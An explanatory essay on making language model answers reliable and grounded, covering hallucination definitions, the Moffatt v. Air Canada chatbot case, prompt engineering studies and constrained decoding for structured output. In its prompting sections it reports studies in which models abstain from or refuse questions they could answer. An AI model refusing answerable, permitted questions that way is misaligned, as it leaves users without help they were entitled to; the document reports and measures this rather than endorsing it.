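# Prompting, structured output, chain of thought, retrieval and human feedback as ways to make language models reliable and grounded

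## What does it mean for an answer to be reliable or grounded?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text. LLMs answer questions, summarise documents and hold conversations, both in general chatbots such as ChatGPT and in the assistants on company websites. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are correct. Developers use five main methods to make those answers more dependable: prompt engineering, structured output, chain-of-thought reasoning, retrieval-augmented generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. "Dependable" covers several properties that people often confuse, and a method can improve one without changing the others.

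### How a language model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that the model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the vectors of the text so far to estimate a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model's context is everything available to it at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the earlier messages and any documents. After the words "You can claim the discount within", the tokens "30" and "90" may both be likely, so the customer could see either number, depending on the draw.

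The probabilities come from training. A training program runs the model over an enormous collection of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that this token becomes more probable in that context and the others less. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises

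−Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

which is the sum, over all the tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token with a predicted probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a predicted probability of 1% adds 4.6.

This formula does not measure whether a sentence is true. Training on a false sentence makes the model more likely to repeat it, just as training on a true one does, and no step checks the finished model's output against the world. Models still acquire a great deal of factual knowledge this way, because they need it to predict text such as an encyclopedia well. But when a fact is rare in the training text, or writers express it inconsistently, a false continuation can become more probable than the true one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces this problem to imbalance in the data.

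In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever order the words come out in. They reject the explanation that generating one word at a time is to blame, because human speakers also produce one word at a time.

### Four properties of an answer

A statement is factually accurate if it is true of the world. "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris" is accurate. Checking accuracy requires an authority outside the model. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark for false or unsupported output, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that such an authority can be hard to define and is sometimes disputed.

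A statement is grounded if an identifiable source, such as a supplied document or a cited page, supports it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a test in which a human judge decides whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where s is the statement and P is the source passage. In their example, a chatbot says of the Beatles guitarist George Harrison, "he was 25 years old". The judge first uses the conversation to work out the full claim, which is that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The test allows simple inference, so a Wikipedia paragraph with his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports the statement even though it doesn't contain the number 25. The test doesn't assess the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues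 treat as a separate measurement.

A model is consistent across runs if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of early 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model can also be consistently wrong, so consistency is useful only together with accuracy. Researchers usually use "reliability" to mean both, so a reliable model answers correctly every time, including when the user words the question slightly differently.

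Answering correctly on every repeated run and every variant of a question is a much harder standard than answering correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% under the harder standard. Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The figures are also not everyday error rates, because the test was built from questions that had already tripped up at least one model, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. They do show that a high score on single tries is a poor guide to how often a user who asks again will get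 a different answer.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicted a 70% chance. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which use the probability the model assigned to each answer letter as its confidence. Those probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct after the initial training on text, but matched less well after reinforcement learning. More generally, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct.

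Calibration does not make a model accurate. Someone who knows nothing and puts 25% on each of four options is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated after its initial training on text will make errors. Their theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. The model's error rate on these facts is at least the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text, minus a term for miscalibration and some small corrections. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how many had not been seen at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

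The theorem does not make errors inevitable for every system. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make none. But it would fit the distribution of ordinary text very badly, and the training formula penalises a bad fit. In later stages of training, developers could reward models for admitting ignorance. Models still guess after those stages, which has more to do with how people grade them.

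### True but unsupported, supported but false

An answer can be accurate without being grounded in its source, or grounded without being accurate. Bang and colleagues illustrate the first case with a document which states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the Games were held according to the document and answers "Paris", the answer is true but contradicts the document. "Mars" would be fully grounded but false. Whether a user needs groundedness or accuracy depends on the task. Someone checking a translation or a summary needs the model to stick to the text, errors included, while someone booking a hotel needs the right city.

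Researchers define "hallucination" in incompatible ways, some by whether the output is true and others by whether it is grounded. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood. Bang and colleagues define it as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the context, whether or not it is true. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also defines it purely as a lack of groundedness. Its definition covers claims whose cited source does not exist or does not contain the claim, and excludes reasoning mistakes such as 1 + 1 = 3. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition, which includes anything incorrect, unsupported or irrelevant to the user's question.

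The definition of hallucination affects how many a study counts. Suppose a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked a year later to name the latest Summer Olympics, and answers "Tokyo". Under Kalai and colleagues' definition, this is a hallucination because it is a plausible falsehood. Zhao and colleagues would class it as an "outdatedness hallucination". Bang and colleagues explicitly say it is not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data and the facts have since changed. The meaning of "extrinsic" hallucination also varies. Bang and colleagues use the term for output that conflicts with the training data, while Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use it for output that conflicts with established facts. A hallucination rate of 30% therefore means little unless one knows what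 the researchers counted.

### Evidence and common ground

"Grounding" also has an older meaning, from the study of conversation, where common ground is what the speakers both understand to be meant. The philosopher Paul Grice brought the term "common ground" into the field in lectures of 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. In *Grounding in communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) used "grounding" to mean building that common ground. On their account, a speaker has asked a question only when they have uttered it and both people believe that the listener has understood it, to a standard "sufficient for current purposes". People establish this understanding by confirming, rephrasing and asking questions in return.

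Computer scientists borrowed the word "grounding" but use it in a weaker sense. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found that NLP researchers used it for almost any link between text and data, and they distinguished two patterns of exchange. In static grounding, a person asks for the weather, the system queries a database and returns the result, and everyone assumes that the question was clear and the database correct. In dynamic grounding, the system may first ask what the person means, and the two go back and forth until they agree, before the system queries the database. Most research at the time assumed the static pattern.

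The two meanings of "grounded" need separate names because an answer can fit one but not the other. If a traveller asks, "Can I still get the discount?", an assistant can quote the correct rule and still answer the wrong question because it never established whether the traveller had already flown. "Grounded" is best kept for answers supported by a source, and "common ground" for a shared understanding of the question.

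### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a wrong answer of this everyday kind. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers at a reduced price after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

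The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", where Air Canada stated that, contrary to the reply, the policy did not cover requests made after the journey. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets at $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November, but the airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

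Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also rejected the airline's argument about the link, because Air Canada had not explained why the policy page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

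The reply was ungrounded even though it cited a source, because the linked page did not support the claim that customers could apply after travelling. But the case is weaker evidence about language models than people often assume, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. It may have been a set of outdated scripted replies.

### Where the five methods act

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant, which is a language model, whether they can claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline's current policy requires them to apply before departure, but an older version, still in the airline's files, allowed claims for 30 days after the return flight. The assistant might answer "no" from its training alone, which would be correct but unsupported. It might also answer "yes, within 30 days" and cite the old page, in which case the answer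 would have support but be wrong.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that no single technique deals with every kind of failure, and the five methods intervene at different points. Prompt engineering changes the instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only from current policy. Structured output restricts the choice of tokens so that the reply fits a fixed form, such as one field for the decision and another for the rule behind it. Chain of thought adds text before the answer, in which the model can compare the flight date with the deadline. Retrieval-augmented generation changes the evidence in the context by searching the airline's files and adding the relevant passages before the model answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the model's weights. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict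 their preferences, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer.

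## How much can the wording of a prompt do?

A prompt is the text that someone gives a model, and prompt engineering means writing that text to get better answers. In a company's assistant, much of this work goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. The probability of every token depends on the context, so a change to the prompt can change the whole answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, so an instruction stops having an effect when the developer deletes it.

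### The main devices

The simplest technique is to state the task and its limits, such as which fares the assistant covers and how long a reply may be. Developers can also include worked examples, usually a few questions with good answers, and the model tends to continue the pattern. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that results with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, varied drastically with the wording and order of the examples. Later models may not need such carefully written examples, though phrasing and the requested format can still affect their output.

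Many prompts assign a role ("You are an expert in airline policy"). Others restrict the evidence ("Answer only from the text below") or let the model say it doesn't know. "Think step by step" is also a prompt instruction, but it works by adding reasoning before the answer.

A weak system prompt for the airline's assistant might read: "You are a friendly expert in airline policy. Help customers with their questions." It sets a tone and leaves open where the answers should come from. A stronger one could contain these lines, followed by the text of the current policy:

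| Line in the system prompt | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| "You answer questions about this airline's bereavement fares and nothing else." | Advice on refunds or visas, which the policy text does not cover |
| "Answer only from the policy text below." | A rule recalled from training, perhaps another airline's |
| "If two versions of a rule differ, use the one marked 'current'." | An answer based on the old 30-day rule |
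| "If the customer has not said whether they have already flown, ask." | A correct answer to the wrong question |
| "Quote the sentence that decides the case." | A decision that neither the customer nor the staff can check |
| "If the policy text does not settle the question, say so and refer the customer to the claims desk." | A guess |
| One worked example, with the decision first and the quoted rule after it | Long replies that bury the decision |

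### Layout, politeness and typing errors

Small changes to a prompt's layout could once change accuracy a great deal. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) sampled ten layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The layouts meant the same thing and differed only in details such as capitalization, spacing, or "(A)" versus "[A]". The best and worst layouts differed in accuracy by a median of 7.5 percentage points, and by as much as 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. A layout that worked well with one model often did not work well with another.

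Politeness also has large effects on single questions, but they follow no rule. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, 100 times for each wording. Across all the questions, it made little difference whether the prompt began "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". On single questions, GPT-4o's share of correct answers differed by up to about 60 percentage points between the two, with the polite wording better on some questions and the order better on others. These are the extremes of 198 questions, but each figure comes from 100 runs, so the differences are too large to be chance. A developer who tried both wordings on only one question could wrongly conclude that one of them is better in general.

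The same experiment separates consistency from knowledge. When the prompt lacked the line telling GPT-4o how to phrase its final answer, the share of questions it got right on all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, but the share it got right on most runs hardly changed.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), helps explain why searching for the best phrasing disappoints. Across four models, how well a particular phrasing suited a particular question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions. A phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question.

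Newer and larger models are less sensitive to some changes in a prompt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and recorded the worst result for each type of change. Stray characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks and blank lines, lowered the score of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points, but lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by less than 2. Typing errors and other damage to words lowered Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases barely affected Opus 4.5 but lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points. The study ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in normal use. All these figures are larger than a typical loss because they reflect the worst results.

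In at least one working system, the wording hardly mattered. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting agent whose developers rephrased the part of its system prompt that explains when to use which tool. Accuracy rose in two domains and fell in the third, by less than 2 points each time. For the airline, all this suggests testing a prompt several times on each of many real questions, including misspelt ones. Refining the prompt's polite phrases is probably wasted effort.

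### Roles and encouragement

"You are an expert in…" is one of the most common ways to open a prompt, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no improvement over a prompt with no role (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*).

Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Giving the model an expert role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Adding irrelevant details, such as the model's name or favourite colour, did more harm, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

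*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, a short expert role lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. One model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no role, but got it wrong as a "math" expert. Expert roles did raise scores on tasks where format and style count, such as extracting information from a text. A "safety monitor" role also raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. The study used open models, some of them small, and the size of the effect varied between them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a role can select a manner of answering that the model already has, but calling the model an "airline expert"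 doesn't give it the airline's policies.

Emotional appeals also have little effect on accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), adding phrases of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity to prompts changed accuracy by about 2% at most.

### "Answer only from the text below"

Instructions about which evidence to use have much larger effects. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a factual question together with a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. When told "Based ONLY on document", the models gave the false answer almost every time. When told "Use your own knowledge", they gave it 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

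So a few words can largely decide which source a model uses, although one model still followed the false sentence in most cases when the prompt told it not to. The restriction also makes the model rely on the text even when it is false or out of date, like the airline's old policy.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Models often guess when they lack evidence, and a sentence in the prompt can reduce this. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, added a system prompt that included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when evidence was lacking. Models abstained more often, without a significant drop in their answers to answerable questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a less favourable result. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o declined every question it should have, but it also declined 10% of the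 answerable ones.

The harm can be much greater. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic questions, each with a definite answer of true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered average accuracy by 19.8 points. When they removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. Guessing alone would give 50%, so a model that could work out about a third of these questions and guessed the rest would get a similar score. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable, but for a good share of them the models could have worked out the answer.

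Surprisingly, an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect as "Unknown". One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. On ordinary four-option questions, the extra option did little harm. These results are a reason to tie the permission to a condition, as the airline's prompt does with "if the policy text does not settle the question", and to count needless refusals as well as wrong answers.

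### How many instructions can a model follow?

System prompts grow because people naturally respond to a bad answer by adding another rule. The IFScale benchmark, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), tested 20 models by having each write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

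Newer models have passed that limit. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test in May 2026 and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models scored 100% at 500 words, so Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip.

Yet *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found that the same GPT-5.5 met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. The paper tested combinations of up to 12 constraints from 36 types, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Of the 15 models tested, 12 fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

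Part of the difference comes from the task. A model can include a word anywhere in a long report, whereas an exact count or a banned letter constrains the whole text. The scoring also differs, because Arize counted the share of instructions that a model followed, while Vasileva counted the answers that followed every instruction. Small error rates compound over many instructions, as they do over repeated questions. If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all of ten instructions 90% of the time and all of a hundred 37% of the time. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent.

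Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found the same collapse with a simpler mix of rules, mostly words to include or avoid in a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero with 80 rules. The rate fell just as low whether the prompt used headings and bullets, plain lines, continuous prose or tables.

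*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes much of the decline to tension and conflict between instructions. Vasileva found almost no interference between pairs, but Vasileva's software discarded incompatible combinations before the test. Companies don't usually screen their prompts this way, so one department's request for short replies may conflict with another's request for three disclaimers.

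Prompts from real applications are harder still. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected such prompts for AI agents and found that performance generally fell as the prompts grew longer. It recommends splitting the work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions. The best model in that test followed fewer than 30% of the prompts completely, according to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), though the models were from 2025 and the figure is probably higher now. For the airline, the number of rules matters less than which ones fail, because a missed greeting is harmless but a missed "use the current version" could lead to another case like *Moffatt*.

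### Context engineering

Many developers now prefer the term "context engineering", which means deciding what information enters the context, how much and when. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) claims that the content of a model's context affects the quality of every response more than anything else does. That content includes the instructions, the earlier conversation, stored notes and outside documents. *Context Engineering* (2026) also advocates the approach, but says prompt engineering is still useful when one person asks one question and gets one answer.

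Jeripity Venkata's experiment best supports this view. Adding one false sentence to the context led GPT-5.5 to the false answer 98.4% of the time, even without any instruction about sources. No role or polite wording has an effect as large and consistent as that. In the airline's prompt, the pasted policy probably improves accuracy more than all the lines above it.

More context is not always better. In a second experiment, Eliav wrote a program to generate an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Eliav then put between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it in the context and asked about single facts. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model found 98% to 100% of the facts. At 128,000, Claude Haiku found only 38% when the text was plain, but 82% to 87% in the other three layouts. At 512,000, Sonnet 5 did best with plain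 text (87%) and worst with prose and with headings and bullets (both 67%). Layout again mattered near the limit of what a model could handle, but its effect was not predictable.

Some models declined to answer more often as the text got longer. When a question contained a false claim, Haiku's refusals rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000. Invented facts made up a minority of the errors, and no model invented an answer to any of the 5,760 questions about facts missing from the encyclopedia. These were simple lookups in tidy text, so models could do worse on real policy questions.

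The evidence supports context engineering over searching for magic phrases, but wording still matters. The phrase "Based ONLY on document" changed the answers a great deal. The phrases that matter tend to be those that tell the model something about the task or the evidence.

### What a prompt cannot do

If the developer forgets to paste in the policy, the line "Quote the sentence that decides the case" does not supply the missing text. The model may well produce a plausible sentence of airline policy, because that is a likely continuation. Permission to abstain makes this less likely. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens with a probability, and the experiments with "Unknown" and "Cerulean" show that the words can appear even when the model could have answered.

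*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, says that language models are "being cajoled, not programmed". An instruction such as "answer only from the policy text" makes a grounded answer more likely, but ungrounded answers remain possible. If an assistant follows the instruction 99% of the time and handles 10,000 questions a day, about 100 replies a day will break it. The prompt can't block those replies, so a company that needs a guarantee has to use software that restricts or checks what the model writes.

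## Does a fixed output format make answers more reliable?

Software can guarantee the form of a reply, which matters when another program has to read it. If the airline's assistant sends its decisions to a refund system, the system needs to find the decision in the same place every time. Developers usually ask for JSON, a text format that gives each piece of data a name:

`{"rule": "Customers must apply before departure.", "decision": "deny"}`

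A schema lists the fields a reply must contain and the kind of value each may hold, such as a number, a date or one word from a fixed list. A program can check any reply against the schema, but this check does not show whether the values are correct, for example whether "deny" is the right decision.

### Asking, training and constraining

The weakest method is to ask for the format in the prompt, and the results can depend heavily on how the request is worded. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0% on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, with a basic prompt and 95.2% with an optimised one. An answer counted only if a program could extract it, so a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

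A developer can also train the model to follow schemas. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assembled 36,960 real schemas for this purpose. Training makes valid output more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The strictest method is constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that, on the company's own test of complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model produced valid output less than 40% of the time. A GPT-4o model trained on schemas reached 93%, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%. Even then, a reply could break the schema if the model refused an unsafe request or reached its length limit. OpenAI also warned that the values inside a valid reply could still be wrong.

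### How constrained decoding works

The procedure has five steps:

1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every text the schema permits.
2. It works out from the grammar and the text so far which tokens may come next. An opening brace is valid at the start of a reply, for example, but not halfway through a field's name.
3. It masks all the other tokens by setting their probabilities to 0.
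4. It renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1.
5. It draws a token from the new distribution, adds it to the text and goes back to step 2.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write steps 3 and 4 as a formula. If P(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens, the new probability is

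P′(t) = P(t) / Z if t is allowed, and 0 if it is not.

Suppose the airline's claim form has a field for the date of the return flight, and the traveller hasn't mentioned one. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.7 and gives two dates probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. (This example treats each date as one token, though a real date takes several.) The schema requires a date, so Z is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

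| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| "3 May" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| "10 May" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The form will now contain an invented date on every run, and "3 May" on two runs out of three. Nothing in the finished form shows that the model's most likely answer was "unknown". *Structured outputs create false confidence*, a blog post by the software vendor BoundaryML, gives another example, in which a program that extracts data from receipts receives a picture of an elephant. The model needs some way to reply that the picture isn't a receipt.

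The usual fix is to let the field be empty. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program extracts tasks from meeting notes, and the due date can be either text or `null`, the JSON value for "nothing here". If the airline does the same and the model moves its 0.7 probability from "unknown" to `null`, the mask no longer removes it. The field is then empty on 70% of runs but still contains an invented date on the other 30%. The prompt or the schema also has to explain that `null` means "not stated". Otherwise the model may keep the 0.7 on "unknown", which the mask will still remove.

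### How far the guarantee extends

Constrained decoding guarantees only the rules that the software can enforce. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas. For simple schemas of the kind that describe a tool's inputs, all six produced valid output at least 86% of the time. For schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the best system, Guidance, reached 41%, and Outlines reached 3%, largely because it timed out. The small Llama model used in these tests reached 13% without constraints.

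The systems also failed in different ways. OpenAI's accepted 9% of these large schemas and produced valid output for every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% but produced valid output for 28%, because it left some rules unenforced. A developer would normally notice a rejected schema during testing, but may not notice an unenforced rule until a customer's form arrives with invalid data. The software has probably improved since, but its output still needs to be validated.

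The effect on speed also depends on the software. Geng and colleagues found that Guidance roughly halved the time per token, because it can fill in some tokens without running the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown of 5% to 27% on a recent system, whereas *When Correct Isn't Usable* reports replies that took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

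Masking can also distort the choice between valid answers. The software checks whether the next token is allowed, but not how likely the model is to continue from there to a valid answer. Suppose the form accepts only "refund denied" or "claim allowed", and the model's probabilities for complete answers are as follows:

| Complete answer | Model alone | Token-by-token masking | Grammar-aligned decoding |
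|---|---|---|---|
| "refund granted" (not a permitted value) | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| "refund denied" | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| "claim allowed" | 40% | 40% | 87% |

The model's answer begins with "refund" 60% of the time, which the mask allows because one permitted answer starts with that word. The mask then blocks "granted", so the answer can only end with "denied". As a result, 60% of the masked answers reject the claim, although 94% of the model's answers without the mask were in the customer's favour.

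Grammar-aligned decoding aims to remove each invalid answer as a whole and rescale the probabilities of the rest, which gives the last column. According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), exact sampling from that distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the methods that learn from earlier attempts need many samples for each prompt and a lot of computation. A precaution that needs less computation is to list the permitted values in the prompt, so that the model rarely starts writing "refund granted".

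### Do formats harm reasoning?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, the same questions with increasingly strict output formats. Stricter formats generally lowered scores on three reasoning tests. On classification, where the model picks an answer from a fixed list, JSON often did as well as free text or better.

One cause was the order of the fields. In a test of joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON replies always put the answer before the reasoning. A model writes its tokens in order, so it can't use reasoning that comes after the answer to improve that answer.

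In *Say What You Mean*, a reply written for .txt, the company that makes Outlines, Kurt objected that Tam and colleagues had used different prompts for free text and for JSON. One JSON prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, a field or even JSON. Kurt reran the three reasoning tests on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher on each. The company sells structured generation, and its largest gain, on the last-letter test, amounts to about six questions out of 150. But the criticism of the prompts is sound, and Geng and colleagues also found that structured output did better. On the same three tests, with a reasoning field before the answer, the best constrained system beat unconstrained output by more than 3 points each time.

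*CRANE* gives a theoretical reason why some formats must make answers less reliable. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single step, and its fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute in that step. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no such model could always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A model allowed to write out intermediate steps can solve the problem. The proof covers grammars with a finite set of possible answers, so it doesn't apply to a schema with an open-ended reasoning field.

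CRANE lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between two markers that enclose the final expression. On maths problems with symbols in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 29% when the grammar applied throughout, 29% when it reasoned freely with no grammar, and 38% with CRANE. All nine models in that test did best with CRANE, by margins of 2 to 10 points.

Two studies from 2026 separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and their results conflict. Lee and colleagues tested six open models on maths, science and logic in four formats. Verma tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems in JSON.

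| Study | Model | Change from asking (points) | Further change from constraining (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Average of six open models | −3.9 | −1.6 |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | +4.2 | −1.2 |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b | +5.7 | −4.4 |
| Verma | Llama 3.1 8B | −3.4 | −25.3 |

Verma concludes that the decoder causes most of the loss in accuracy, but the evidence comes mainly from Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues tested the same model on the same kind of problem, and it scored about 80% without constraints in both studies. Constrained decoding lowered the score to 55% in Verma's study but raised it to as much as 84% in Geng's. The difference must come largely from the prompt, the schema or the software, rather than from masking itself.

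Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the expected accuracy of the final answer if the prompt, the required format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Masking divides the probability of the correct answer by a number no greater than 1, so that probability can only stay the same or rise. In their experiments on open models, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding given the same prompts. The most consistent gains came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring exactly four letters when the question lists four names.

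The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer. This assumption fails for the claim form, where the schema excludes the correct answer, "unknown", and its probability falls from 0.7 to 0. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. By that standard, masking does no harm in the refund example, even though the chance of a wrongful "refund denied" rises from 6% to 60%. A wrongful denial is worse for the airline than a malformed reply, which software would catch.

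Most of the evidence now suggests that masking harms accuracy only slightly, and that making the model reason within the format harms it more. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text first, then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. Accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Letting the model think before its formatted reply raised accuracy about as often but lowered it in 11. Very small models may have more trouble. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that following a schema can use up a meaningful share of the capacity of a model with under 3 billion parameters.

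Newer commercial models lose little or no accuracy. When Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored about as well as in free text, or better. However, with the format enforced, GPT-5.4 nano did well in JSON but its maths score fell by 59 points in XML, an older data format. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which are valid XML but don't answer the question.

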